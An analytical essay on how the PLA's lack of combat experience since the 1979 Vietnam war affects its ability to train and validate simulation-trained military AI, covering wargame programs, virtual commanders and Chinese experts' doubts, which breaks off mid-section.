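# The PLA's lack of combat experience since 1979 and its effect on trusting military AI

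## The PLA's combat record since 1979

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, has about two million troops. Its last major war was a month-long invasion of northern Vietnam in February and March 1979. Its planners now prepare for what they call intelligentized warfare, in which artificial intelligence is used throughout sensing, decision-making and weapons.

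AI systems learn from examples, and an armed force that has fought recently can supply some of them from its own combat data, meaning sensor readings, decisions, losses and outcomes from real engagements. The PLA has almost no such data from a modern war, and the only fighting it can produce in quantity is simulated. A program can learn by playing a very large number of simulated engagements or wargames (rule-based contests in which people or programs command opposing forces). A system trained mainly in this way is simulation-trained AI.

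A military without war experience may have both more reason to rely on such AI and less ability to know whether it works. The lack of real combat records makes a synthetic substitute attractive, but it also leaves nothing to check the substitute against. Some analysts think combat experience matters less than either of these claims assumes.

Engineers test a system in two ways. Verification means checking that they built it as specified. If the specification gives a missile a range of 200 kilometres, a wargame program in which that missile never hits anything at 250 kilometres passes the check. Validation means checking that a model matches the real world well enough for its intended use, for instance that a real missile, fired by a tired crew through jamming, behaves roughly as it does in the program. Unlike verification, which needs only the specification and the software, validation needs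 outside evidence, and for a model of war the most direct evidence comes from a war. The PLA's ability to validate such models therefore depends partly on its combat record, which the usual shorthand, "no combat since 1979", describes slightly inaccurately.

### The 1979 war with Vietnam

Xiaoming Zhang's *China's 1979 War with Vietnam* (2005) reconstructs the campaign from internal PLA documents and generals' memoirs. Deng Xiaoping and his colleagues wanted to "teach Vietnam a lesson", punishing a former ally for border incidents, its treatment of ethnic Chinese and its alliance with the Soviet Union. They also wanted to put pressure on Vietnam's northern border while its army was moving into Cambodia. In December 1978 the Central Military Commission (CMC), which commands the PLA, ordered a two-week war that would go no deeper than 50 kilometres. The general whom Deng sent to inspect the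 troops in January found them so unready that he asked for a month's delay. China assembled more than 300,000 troops and attacked on 17 February along a front of about 900 kilometres. The PLA captured three provincial capitals and had withdrawn from Vietnam by 16 March.

Estimates of casualties in the 1979 war with Vietnam vary widely. The Chinese sources that Zhang used give 6,900 Chinese dead and some 15,000 wounded. Western scholars most often cite as many as 25,000 dead and 37,000 wounded. The Hoover Institution estimates roughly 30,000 dead and 35,000 wounded on each side, but warns that both governments' figures are unverified. At the time, Hanoi Radio claimed 42,000 Chinese killed and wounded, while Beijing claimed 57,000 Vietnamese. The highest of these figures for Chinese dead is more than four times the lowest. Losses are among the most basic results a combat model has to reproduce,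 so this uncertainty makes it hard for anyone outside China to use the war as a test case. The PLA presumably has more detailed data, since one internal record that Zhang cites counts 10,202 wounded in the hospitals of a single military region.

The war went badly as a military operation, but Zhang regards it as a strategic success for Beijing because it tied down Vietnamese forces in the north and showed that Moscow would not come to Vietnam's aid.

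Two military regions, Guangzhou in the east and Kunming in the west, ran the invasion without a joint headquarters. In *Deng Xiaoping's Long War*, Zhang (2015) reports finding no source that mentions any coordination between them. Kunming got a new commander in January, and four days into the invasion he was in hospital in Beijing with a bleeding stomach. On the eastern front, Xu Shiyou delayed the assault on Cao Bang, his first big objective, because two flanking divisions had bogged down in roadless jungle. He and his staff took days to realise that only a small force was covering the Vietnamese retreat from the city. Meanwhile, the deputy whose troops were nearest to Cao Bang had lost his command because investigators were looking into his conduct during the Cultural Revolution.

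When the PLA went to war with Vietnam in 1979, it had fought no major war since Korea, so no officer at or below battalion level had ever been in combat. Senior veterans went down to the units to help, but junior officers still struggled to act on their own judgement, and some read maps poorly. The maps, printed in 1965 from a French edition of 1938, were also poor, and units using them regularly got lost. Forty-seven years have now passed since the war with Vietnam, compared with twenty-six between that war and Korea.

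The PLA's infantry and tanks had not trained together. Soldiers riding on tanks tied themselves on with ropes to avoid falling off, then could not get free when the Vietnamese opened fire. Tank crews often advanced without infantry beside them or any direct way to talk to infantry units, and they took 87 per cent of their total damage in the first four days. The air force flew 8,500 patrol sorties but could not leave Chinese airspace without the CMC's express permission. When commanders on the ground asked for air support, the General Staff told them to use artillery. The PLA therefore learned nothing about bombing in support of its own troops from its biggest operation since Korea.

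The force had to improvise its supply because it lacked the depots and trucks to move what it needed smoothly. It used about 700 tons of ammunition and 700 tons of fuel a day, and lost a good deal of its supplies to mismanagement and Vietnamese sabotage. As the troops advanced, more of them had to guard the roads behind them.

In one planning error, PLA staff officers believed they had assembled eight soldiers for every Vietnamese defender because they had left out the militia. Around Cao Bang alone there were 40,000 to 50,000 militia members, which cut the advantage to about two to one, and by the PLA's own account they resisted harder than the regulars. The PLA discovered the mistake by fighting. A wargame run on the planners' figures could have passed every verification test and still given the wrong answer, because it would have made correct calculations from false assumptions about the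 enemy.

After the 1979 war with Vietnam, every unit wrote a summary of its experience, and the PLA drew lessons about combined arms, command, intelligence and transport. But Zhang argues that the leadership judged the war by its political result and so treated the tactical failures as secondary. The PLA was least honest about air power, and the war did not correct one of its larger doctrinal errors. Chinese textbooks continued to credit the air force's deterrent effect for the absence of Vietnamese aircraft, and one marshal praised the decision to keep Chinese planes at home as ingenious.

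### Clashes and missions after 1979

The border stayed violent for most of the next decade. Zhang counts at least six major clashes between July 1980 and January 1987. The largest came in 1984 at Laoshan, a group of heights the Vietnamese call Vi Xuyen, where Chinese troops took the high ground in spring and held it against a large counterattack in July. It was also the last battle in which Chinese tanks fought, according to The National Interest's *How The 1979 China-Vietnam War Forever Reshaped Asia* (2020). Charlie Gao writes in *Humiliating*, an article on the war and its aftermath, that the PLA used the Laoshan sector to test new equipment and organisation, develop a new group of leaders and gain the experience from which it built its special forces. Minnie Chan, in *China military*, a 2020 report for the South China Morning Post, dates the PLA's last real combat to the 1980s, which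 is more accurate than 1979.

Gao's claim that the modern PLA was born on this border is plausible for the army but much less so for the rest of the PLA. At Laoshan, infantry and artillery fought over hilltops close to Chinese supply roads. The PLA could learn about gunnery, patrolling and how troops hold up under shelling, but nothing about winning control of the air or carrying an army across water.

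The Chinese navy fought Vietnamese forces on 14 March 1988 at Johnson South Reef, in the Spratly Islands of the South China Sea. Chinese frigates sank two Vietnamese transports and wrecked a landing ship, killing 64 Vietnamese. China acknowledged one wounded, while Vietnam claimed six Chinese dead. The Chinese crews gained experience of firing on people, which few of their successors have had. But because the warships were firing on transports, the battle shows little about how a fleet would cope with anti-ship missiles, submarines or hostile aircraft.

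Since then, most of the PLA's operational experience has come from missions other than war. Its navy has escorted ships in the Gulf of Aden since the end of 2008 to protect them from Somali pirates. The crews have learned to operate far from home for months, resupply abroad and work with foreign navies, but their opponents have been lightly armed and in small boats. Chinese peacekeepers have faced deadlier attacks. In 2016, one died in an assault on a United Nations camp in Mali, and two more died that July during fighting in Juba, the capital of South Sudan. Their units gained experience in guarding a camp and evacuating the wounded under fire, but peacekeepers do not plan campaigns or launch attacks. *Learning Without Fighting*, a 2019 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concludes that counter-piracy and peacekeeping give only limited experience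 relevant to a high-end war.

The most recent deadly clash was in June 2020, when Chinese and Indian soldiers fought hand to hand at night in the Galwan valley, on their disputed Himalayan border. India reported 20 dead and China four, while outside estimates of Chinese deaths run as high as 45. Neither side fired a shot in the clash, but later that summer the first shots in 45 years were fired on that border. The reinforcement that followed the clash gave the PLA practice in moving and supplying large forces at high altitude. The hand-to-hand fighting provided almost nothing from which an AI system could learn to find targets or direct fires.

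The PLA has never fought a modern joint war, in which land, sea, air, missile, cyber and space forces fight under a single command against an enemy trying to break the links between them. *Peace Disease* (Seth Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, draws on interviews with military operators from six places, including Japan, India and Taiwan, who had dealt with the PLA directly. It reports that the PLA has improved in almost every area, but predicts that it will have difficulty with joint operations, submarine warfare and dynamic targeting, which means finding, striking and assessing targets that nobody had planned for. These are forecasts, but they concern activities that the PLA has had no chance to practice against a real enemy, either in 1979 or since.

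### Peace disease

"Peace disease" is the PLA's name for the complacency, corruption and unrealistic training caused by a long peace. *China's army infiltrated by 'peace disease' after years without a war* (Chan, 2018) reports on an editorial in the PLA's official newspaper that said the disease had spread throughout the force and warned of serious consequences in any future war. By then, the CMC had sent discipline inspectors to watch drills because some officers were falsifying training data.

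Air University's *Officer and Enlisted Quality Comparison in the US and PLA* explains that soldiers who expect to spend their whole careers at peace put less into exercises than soldiers who expect to need the training. This is not unique to China, but the PLA complains about it unusually openly. Dennis Blasko testified to a commission of the US Congress that official Chinese media had published a large body of self-criticism about the PLA's ability to fight and to command. This criticism had grown in scope and frequency under Xi Jinping, which Blasko took as a reason to doubt that the leadership is confident of beating a modern enemy.

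Party newspapers also publish editorials to exhort the troops and justify the next round of reform, so these editorials are better evidence of what leaders worry about than of how well units would fight. Still, peace disease is a separate problem from inexperience. An army that has not fought could in principle make up for some of the lost experience with hard, honestly recorded exercises. Peace disease undermines those exercises, along with the records that might have substituted for combat data.

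### Data, doctrine and commanders

"Lack of combat experience" covers three different shortages, and AI bears on each of them differently.

Of the PLA's shortages, the shortage of combat data matters most directly to anyone building a model. The PLA's records from Vietnam (unit summaries, medical returns, and ammunition and fuel figures) describe riflemen, towed guns and tanks without proper radios. They contain nothing on how its present radars, missiles and drones behave when an enemy jams them, deceives them or shoots back, or on how long its staffs take to decide under that kind of pressure. Simulation can produce any amount of synthetic data to fill this gap, but somebody has to choose the numbers that go into the simulation, as somebody once chose the eight-to-one ratio.

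The PLA has rewritten its doctrine, its settled view of how it should fight, several times since 1979. Over the past decade it has also set up standing joint commands, a reform that Jones and colleagues expect to improve joint warfighting, but only with long effort to change habits and culture. The PLA has not yet tested any of this against an enemy. Even tested doctrine can fail. In 1979 the generals relied on the most thoroughly tested doctrine in the PLA's history, Mao's principles of concentration and encirclement, which had won a civil war. It did not suit the terrain or the opponent, and their men suffered for it. Testing does give an army some knowledge of where its methods have worked and where they have failed. The PLA lacks that knowledge about the joint methods it now teaches, and building those methods into a program's rules does not supply it.

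Zhang (2010), in *Deng Xiaoping and China's Decision to go to War with Vietnam*, counts only two large-scale military operations by the People's Republic during the Cold War, in Korea and Vietnam, and describes the 1979 war with Vietnam as forgotten history in China.

As late as 2019, according to the CNAS assessment, several members of the CMC were veterans of the war with Vietnam. By the start of 2026, the most senior officer with combat experience was Zhang Youxia, the CMC's vice-chairman, who had fought in 1979 and again, as a regimental commander, at Laoshan in 1984. Liu Zhenli, chief of staff of the CMC's Joint Staff Department, was too young to fight in 1979 but reportedly took part in the border fighting of the mid-1980s.

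The authorities announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli in January 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026). On 28 August the legislature removed both men from the state CMC, which works as one institution with its Party counterpart, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). That same week an advisory body dropped Zhao Zongqi, who had commanded the western theatre during the clashes with India. The Politburo met on 21 September and expelled Zhang and Liu from the Party and the military. The official notice, China Military's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), gives violations of discipline and law as the reason.

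The CMC once had seven members and now has two, its chairman, Xi Jinping, and General Zhang Shengmin. Zhang is a vice-chairman and also holds a post in the military's discipline inspection commission, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). Lianhe Zaobao's *PLA units pledge to root out toxic influences and entrenched problems* (2026) reports that he was still vice-chairman in early December, when he briefed a team of political lecturers.

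How much the PLA lost with these men is debatable. Zhang Youxia fought only on the Vietnamese border, with infantry and artillery, more than forty years ago, and would have learned little there about how a missile exchange unfolds. But an officer who has seen firsthand how a confident plan can fail has reason to question a confident forecast, whether it comes from a staff officer or a program. Jones and colleagues think removing so many operational commanders will probably reduce combat effectiveness, and they find it unclear whether the replacements can fight as well as their predecessors.

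Retirements would soon have left the PLA in the same position anyway. A recruit who was eighteen when the invasion began is now sixty-five or sixty-six. One who was eighteen during the last major border clash, in January 1987, is in his late fifties, so a few officers still serving below the top ranks may have come under fire on that border. They too will reach retirement age within about ten years.

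## The case that simulation-trained AI can make up for missing experience

Only another war could give the PLA new veterans. People who look to simulation instead believe that officers gain experience by making many decisions, seeing how each one turns out and adjusting. On this view, the feedback matters more than the fighting itself, and computers can supply far more feedback than wars do.

War is in some ways a poor source of lessons, because it is rare and each battle happens only once. Nobody can rerun the assault on Cao Bang with the two flanking divisions arriving on time, so nobody can say how much their delay affected the outcome. In a simulation, analysts can replay the battle a thousand times, with the divisions late in half the runs and on time in the rest, and compare the results. Simulations also cost little and kill nobody, so commanders can try plans that would be reckless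 in the field.

A program can also play far more simulated battles than a person can fight real ones. Even officers who served through a long war have commanded in perhaps a few dozen serious engagements, and most of what they learned is lost when they retire. Thousands of copies of a program can play at once, at many times the speed of real combat, and pool what they learn.

Officers then need a way to benefit from what the program has learned. As an opponent, the program can play the blue force, the PLA's name for whoever acts as the enemy in an exercise, and exploit officers' mistakes. As an adviser, it can run inside a decision-support system, software that assesses a situation or proposes actions for a human commander to decide on. If every step works, officers who have never been in combat could go to war having lost hundreds of simulated battles to a very good enemy, and with advice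 from a program that has played millions more.

PLA units are already using AI to improve their simulated opponents. *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战* (Zhang, Li and Mao, 2026), an article for PLA Daily, the force's official newspaper, describes a Rocket Force brigade that used AI to upgrade its training simulation after soldiers complained that it felt like playing a game. The system now copies the positions of real troops and equipment into a digital battlefield, where a simulated enemy, the "intelligent blue force", fires virtual munitions at them. Software times each crew's reactions, which instructors used to grade partly on impression. The brigade also no longer has to move troops and secure a range for every contest.

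The air force similarly has pilots on the ground fly virtual J-20, J-16 and J-10C fighters in the same battle as pilots in real aircraft, as *PLA Air Force pilots fly virtual fighters, join real-world counterparts in training* (Liang, 2026) reports. A Chinese military commentator told Liang that this saves fuel, engine wear and ammunition, allows trial and error at low risk, and could provide data for developing AI pilots. PLA Daily's *用AI思维促进实战实训* (2026) describes a fighter pilot receiving flight-data curves and a tactical assessment immediately after a virtual dogfight. Official media have a strong incentive to portray training favorably, and none of these articles compares units that trained this way with units that did not. Although the articles are good evidence that the PLA wants faster and cheaper feedback, they do little to show that the feedback makes its units better.

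### The AlphaZero argument

A bolder version of the case holds that AI could learn war without any human record of it. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Takagi, a colonel in Japan's ground forces, surveyed all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023. Of these, 132 discussed military uses of AI. Forty dealt with military decision-making, more than with unmanned weapons (27), influence operations (14) or battlefield awareness (10).

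Some of these writers expect AI to enter command in three phases. In the first, a language model that has absorbed historical cases answers a commander's questions about similar wars. In the second, it takes the commander's guidance and drafts reconnaissance plans, fire plans and eventually whole operational plans. In the third, AI dominates decisions from planning through combat. To show that the third phase is likely, they cite language models' high scores on the American bar exam and other tests, and infer that AI could also surpass most commanders.

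The PLA Daily writers then draw an analogy with the board game Go. AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, learned first from records of human games and went on to beat the world's best players. Its successor AlphaZero started with only the rules, played against itself and became stronger still. The writers argue that AI can likewise predict future wars without learning from human experience of warfare. This conclusion is convenient for the PLA, which has almost no modern combat records, because it implies that AI doesn't need them.

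AlphaZero learns through self-play, in which the program controls both sides and at first moves almost at random. In each position, a neural network estimates how promising every legal move is and how likely the side to move is to win. A search procedure uses those estimates to look ahead and choose a move. After the game, training adjusts the network to reduce (*z* − *v*)², where *v* is the network's forecast, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, and *z* is the actual result. Training also shifts the network's move estimates towards the moves that the search rated highest. The improved network then plays the next round of games against itself.

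Players learn little from opponents much stronger or weaker than themselves. A program that trains by self-play always has an opponent of its own strength. It can also find moves that human players have overlooked, which impressed Chinese strategists. According to Elsa Kania's *Learning Without Fighting* (2019), an article in the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*, one lesson they drew from AlphaGo's victories was that AI could devise better tactics than a human player in a game comparable to a wargame.

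Some of the PLA Daily writers whom Takagi read think only quantum computers could learn fast enough to keep pace with the fighting, because a modern battlefield network has an enormous number of nodes that interact in countless ways. That would be an obstacle to learning during a battle, but a program that does all its learning beforehand, as AlphaZero did, would not face it in the same form.

Enthusiasm for self-play fits with an older idea in Chinese military writing that first-class armies design wars and second-class armies respond to them. An army that designs a war foresees what form war will take next, finds the enemy's weaknesses and makes the enemy fight under unfamiliar rules. In the future wars that these writers describe, AI controls unmanned weapons, upgrades itself quickly and uses tactics that defy common sense. Nobody has fought such a war, so the PLA would start with no less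 experience of it than any other army, and veterans of older wars might have habits to unlearn. One writer compares the old problems of warfare to the manure that 300,000 horses left on London's streets in the early twentieth century, which seemed an insoluble problem until cars replaced the horses.

Takagi takes this argument seriously but finds historical evidence on both sides. Germany developed its theory of fast armoured warfare in the 1920s, when tanks were still primitive, and in 1940 it defeated a French army with more and better tanks. Giulio Douhet and other theorists of the same decade expected bombing alone to break an enemy's will, yet no country in the Second World War surrendered solely because of strategic bombing. The German example is also less encouraging for the PLA than it looks, because the army that broke through in the Ardennes in May 1940 had tested its methods in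 Poland eight months earlier and had time to correct what went wrong before it faced a stronger opponent.

### Programs against human players, 2017 to 2021

Chinese developers began testing such programs against people soon after AlphaGo's success. In September 2017 the PLA's National Defense University hosted the country's first forum on AI and wargaming, where the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation presented a program called Prophet 1.0. As Kania recounts, Prophet beat human teams by seven games to one without any human intervention, and in December it beat top teams by three to one. In April 2018 an "AI commander program" called Xiao Yi beat players from the Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua University by six to two in a contest run by the state rocket developer, the Chinese Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology.

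The matches were short. If two sides were equal, a given side would win at least seven games out of eight about 4 per cent of the time, at least six out of eight about 14 per cent of the time, and at least three out of four about 31 per cent of the time. Prophet's ten wins in twelve games are fairly strong evidence that it was better at the game than its opponents. Xiao Yi's six wins in eight are weaker evidence. Both results are also eight or nine years old, so they don't show the limit of what a program could do today.

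The simplicity of the games is a bigger limitation. Early contests used fairly simple land warfare scenarios, and the organisers planned to move on to naval, air and cyber battlefields. According to Kania's briefing slides on the national student tournaments, the 2017 game covered tactical attack and defence on land. The 2018 game included the naval battles of 1942 and 1943 around Guadalcanal, as well as a modern fleet action with carriers and submarines. A joint game covering air, sea, space and the electromagnetic spectrum came only in 2019. Prophet's success therefore did not involve the joint operations that the PLA most needs to learn. Xiao Yi competed on decisions in aerospace systems, and it defeated researchers and academics, not commanders.

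The best-known result in air combat dates from June 2021. PLA Daily reported that Fang Guoyu, an experienced pilot who had won an air combat assessment, flew in a simulator against an AI opponent. Fang won at first, but the program learned from each encounter until it could not be beaten. In *Chinese air force applying artificial intelligence to air combat training*, an article for the defence publisher Janes, Tate notes that the newspaper did not describe the scenarios but infers that they were mainly close-range manoeuvres, with short-range missiles or perhaps only cannon. If so, the contest left out long-range combat, in which pilots rely on radar, jamming and missiles fired at targets they cannot see.

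The Fang result is the most persuasive of the three for training. Flight simulators can reproduce the physics of a turning fight quite well because engineers can check them against real aircraft. A pilot who practises against a program in such a simulator learns something about energy, angles and timing that will probably carry over. This doesn't require knowing how the enemy's air force will behave in a war.

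Programs that play broader wargames have done less well against the best humans. AlphaWar, a later system from the Institute of Automation, can learn from military strategists or by playing against itself. Chen reports in *Chinese AI plays war games like a human* that experienced strategists who played with or against it over many rounds failed to recognise it as a machine, but that it trailed the best human players in coordinating units and using weapons. Both skills matter a great deal in a joint operation.

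PLA engineers have also moved away from the pure AlphaZero approach in their own designs. *Research on Learnable Wargame Agent Driven by Battle Scheme* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), from a PLA information engineering university and another PLA unit, describes an agent that begins with a human battle plan. The plan divides the operation into phases and limits which decisions the agent may explore. Within those limits, a neural network learns by imitating prior knowledge and by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and keeping those that bring better results. The agent can search for ways to place and coordinate many pieces that people find hard to work out.

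This is a sensible way to make an enormous search manageable, but it gives up part of the AlphaZero argument, because a program that explores only inside a human plan depends on whoever wrote the plan. If the plan comes from the PLA's current joint operations doctrine, the program can improve the doctrine's details without ever showing that its main idea is wrong.

### A simulated commander and machine-written scenarios

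In 2024 Chen reported in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that a team at the Joint Operations College of the National Defense University, led by the senior engineer Jia Chenxing, had given an AI program supreme command in large computer wargames involving every branch of the PLA. The team kept the program inside a laboratory in Shijiazhuang because only the CMC may mobilise the armed forces.

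Planners want to test joint campaign plans in simulation many times, and each test needs someone to make the senior commander's decisions. Senior commanders are too few and too busy to do this, so the designers built the program to take their place. EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World’s 1st Virtual Military Commander* adds that operators can adjust its personality, making it bold like Peng Dehuai, who led the Chinese forces in Korea, or cautious like the civil war general Lin Biao. The designers also capped its memory, so that it has to discard some knowledge when it reaches the limit, as a human would.

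Press accounts of this journal's papers should be read with some care. In January 2024 the South China Morning Post cited another of its papers in reporting that a military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models. Shares in Baidu, which makes one of those models, fell 11.5 per cent in a day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* examined the paper and found that it described neither a military AI nor any experiment on Baidu's model.

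The abstract of *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia, Ming and Ge, 2025) is more modest than the headlines. It proposes a framework for imitating how a human commander thinks, so that simulated campaigns can run without people. The framework is based on a theory from natural decision-making, the study of how experienced people decide under pressure, often by recognising a situation as similar to one they have met before. The abstract doesn't mention self-play or match results.

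Unlike AlphaZero, a virtual commander of this kind is designed to imitate human judgment rather than surpass it, so it needs experience to imitate. According to the EurAsian Times, its default setting is a seasoned and brilliant strategist who recalls similar situations. The PLA has very few living commanders like that, and the two generals the article offers as models made their reputations before 1954. The program could still be very useful for running a plan through a thousand variations, but it cannot add knowledge of modern war that its designers lack.

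Language models now do some of the work of writing simulations. Defense One (2025) reported that the PLA wants them to produce detailed, realistic training scenarios with a fraction of the time and staff. *A Review of Intelligent Generation of Combat Simulation Scenarios* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the available techniques, and *An Automated Generation Method for Combat Simulation Scenarios* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a working method for army tactics. A language model splits a written description of a battle into sections, then several AI agents extract the units, places and actions and link them in a database. The system matches these elements to ready-made templates, fills in the segments in parallel and joins them into a complete scenario. On the team's test set, it was faster than other methods and got more of the elements right.

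"Right" in that test means faithful to the written description, whether or not the described battle could happen. The method helps a staff turn an idea for a battle into a runnable simulation, and it removes a bottleneck on how many different battles a program can train on.

Reuters reported that a civilian team at Xi'an Technological University used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job the researchers said would take human planners 48 hours. Defensemirror.com's *Chinese Researchers Deploy DeepSeek AI to Simulate Military Scenarios* (2025) names Fu Yanfang as the team's leader and says the system generated the scenarios itself. The 48-hour estimate gives planners about 17 seconds per scenario, which is too little time to examine a battle properly, so each scenario was probably a small variation in terrain, forces or other settings.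 Such variations help show which assumptions a plan depends on, but they provide much less experience than 10,000 separate battles would.

### Training officers or replacing them

Foreign analysts mostly agree that the PLA's interest in these tools is related to its inexperience. Kania made the connection early, in a *China Brief* article that treats AI wargaming as a way for the PLA to learn when it can't learn from fighting, and as part of a wider tendency to use AI to compensate for weaknesses it sees in itself. Kania expected the games to train officers, generate data for machine learning and shape new ideas about how to fight, but also asked whether the PLA might overestimate how far their lessons apply to real war, and so misjudge the military balance. In 2019 the PLA appeared to be doing more work on AI wargaming than the United States.

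Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, sees two uses for simulation. It trains forces that have never fought, and the records of that training become data for an eventual "command brain", an AI system for battlefield command that PLA researchers place in the distant future. This is attractive because each exercise serves both purposes. The records are real evidence of what officers decided and how long they took, but the outcomes of those decisions come from the simulation and reflect its programmers' assumptions about how battles unfold. A command brain trained on this data would learn those assumptions along with how PLA officers behave in exercises.

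Nouwens also suggests that if corruption persists among senior officers, the leadership might turn to AI in command to guard against disloyalty, a motive unrelated to combat skill. The lack of trustworthy data sets, the shortage of talent, and worries about bias, reliability and political risk all hinder such a move.

The largest body of evidence about what the PLA is trying to obtain comes from its own shopping lists. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Several asked for help with command decisions:

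- One wanted predictions of the future direction of certain types of events, based on their time, place and circumstances.
- At least one sought to help operational commanders plan responses to major events at home and abroad.
- One called for control of more than 80 airborne systems at once, over distances of more than 200 miles.
- One specified support for deep reinforcement learning, with feedback on how humans or software agents used simulation models.

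The last of these is closest to a program that learns to command in simulation. The 9,000 requests range from facial recognition cameras to torpedo guidance, and the researchers chose not to count them by task because many were vague or covered several tasks. They also left most requests about education and training for later work. Their study therefore has much more information on AI as an adviser than on AI as a training opponent.

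Most of the requests had small budgets, and many required delivery within three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. Probasco and colleagues could not tell which projects produced working systems or whether any unit adopted them. They think decision-support systems matter especially to the PLA because it distrusts its officers' judgment. Units seldom explain their purchases in procurement requests, so the evidence for this motive comes mainly from other sources, such as the self-criticism in Chinese official media.

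Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026), in the *Foreign Affairs* article *China's AI Arsenal*, suggest that decision-support systems might let PLA leaders overcome their limited battlefield experience. They warn, however, that the PLA may be tempted to use AI as an alternative to a "weak, inexperienced officer corps", and that relying on it too heavily could lead to misread signals and unsound decisions. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, surveyed PLA Daily and found almost no support for replacing commanders with AI.

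The case for simulation is considerably stronger for training officers with AI than for replacing their judgment in command. An officer who loses fifty games to a strong AI-run blue force keeps whatever skill the games built, even if enemy jamming shuts the program down on the first day of a war. Someone who has only learned to follow the program's advice would then have no such skill to rely on. The case is strongest for skills such as flying or gunnery, where ordinary peacetime trials can show whether the simulator is accurate.

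### What the case depends on

The case depends on the simulated war resembling the real one. In Go, AlphaZero practised on the same board it competed on, so the result *z* that corrected its forecasts was always the true result. In a wargame, *z* comes from rules that people wrote about how far away radars can detect targets, how often missiles hit and when troops give up.

The AlphaZero argument does not account for the two uses of human records, as examples of how to play and as evidence of what the rules are. AlphaZero showed that a program can do without the examples, but its designers gave it the complete and correct rules of Go. For war, much of the evidence about the rules comes from human experience of fighting, which the PLA lacks. Hu Xiaofeng, who designed the PLA's first large computer wargame, has related doubts. Rong and Hu (2025) wrote in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*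 that even human-level AI could not grasp the practical side of war.

Running a simulation more times does not correct wrong assumptions built into it. Suppose planners intend to fire four missiles at a ship that one hit would disable, and the simulation gives each missile an independent 50 per cent chance of getting through. At least one missile will hit in about 94 per cent of runs (1 − 0.5⁴), and ten thousand runs would estimate that figure to within about half a percentage point. If enemy jamming actually cuts each missile's chance to 20 per cent, the true figure is about 59 per cent (1 − 0.8⁴), and another million runs would not bring the simulation's estimate any closer to it.

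A learning program can make such an error worse. It looks for whatever wins under the rules it has, so if those rules overrate a missile, it will build its tactics around that missile. In self-play, the enemy is a copy of the program and may never try what a real opponent would. People have beaten strong self-play programs at Go with such tactics.

Supporters of simulation can fairly reply that no model is perfect and that a commander choosing between plans only needs the better plan to come out ahead. It often will, since four missiles are better than two whether each has a 50 per cent or a 20 per cent chance of success. But suppose the simulation assumes 50 per cent, the real figure is 20 per cent, and the alternative is an air attack that would succeed 70 per cent of the time. The simulation would rate the four missiles higher, with a 94 per cent chance of success, but in the real war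 their chance would be 59 per cent and the air attack would be the better choice.

The PLA's own training contains assumptions like this one. In the Rocket Force brigade's exercise, a crew jammed an approaching drone, and the controllers announced that the jamming had failed because the drone could resist it. The crew then aimed a weapon at the drone as it came within a kilometre. This was useful practice in reacting to a failure, but the controllers had decided beforehand that the jamming would fail, and the PLA has no combat record from which to estimate how often it would.

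## The case that AI cannot be trusted without combat data

Some Chinese defence experts doubt that simulation can substitute for combat experience. In their own journals, they argue that a country that has not fought a war in more than forty years lacks both the data to train military AI and the means to check it. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a paper for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collects their arguments.

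Bresnick searched China's main academic database for papers from 2020 to 2022 whose titles or abstracts paired AI or machine learning with terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability". The search found 130 relevant articles, 59 of which discussed barriers to developing or fielding military AI. PLA-affiliated authors wrote 20 of the 59, researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. The other 11 came from a ministry, companies without clear military links, or authors who gave no affiliation. More than three-quarters of the 59 appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other government bodies. Their authors were writing for other Chinese specialists and had little reason to mislead foreigners.

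The writers Bresnick studied may have had other reasons not to be candid. Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, and censors can remove whole publications. Bresnick therefore also counted recommendations as evidence, reading a call for better sensors as a sign that the present ones are poor. That is reasonable, but engineers also recommend research because they want funding for it. Self-censorship would understate the PLA's problems and grant-seeking would exaggerate them, and outsiders cannot tell which effect is stronger. Many of the writers also have no access to secret programmes, and Bresnick does not claim that these writers influence the PLA.

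The newest of these papers dates from the end of 2022, which is old for work on AI. Several describe AI as poor at abstract reasoning and fit only for narrow tasks with clear boundaries, a judgment that language models have since made outdated. The papers' arguments about data and testing hold up better, because even a program that reasons well needs data on how often a particular jammer defeats a particular missile.

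### The arguments about data

The plainest argument is that China has no recent war to supply training data. Li Boxia and three colleagues make it in a 2022 paper in the journal of the China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology. It is the only paper that Bresnick cites for this exact point, and much of the rest of the case on data also comes from it. Several other authors worry about scarce training data in general, but the claim that "Chinese experts say the PLA lacks combat data" has fewer sources behind it than the wording suggests.

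The legal scholar Leng Xinyu points out that military systems generate far less data than civilian ones. A company developing self-driving cars can collect data from ordinary traffic every day, but a navy in peacetime fires few of its anti-ship missiles each year, and none at a crew that is defending itself.

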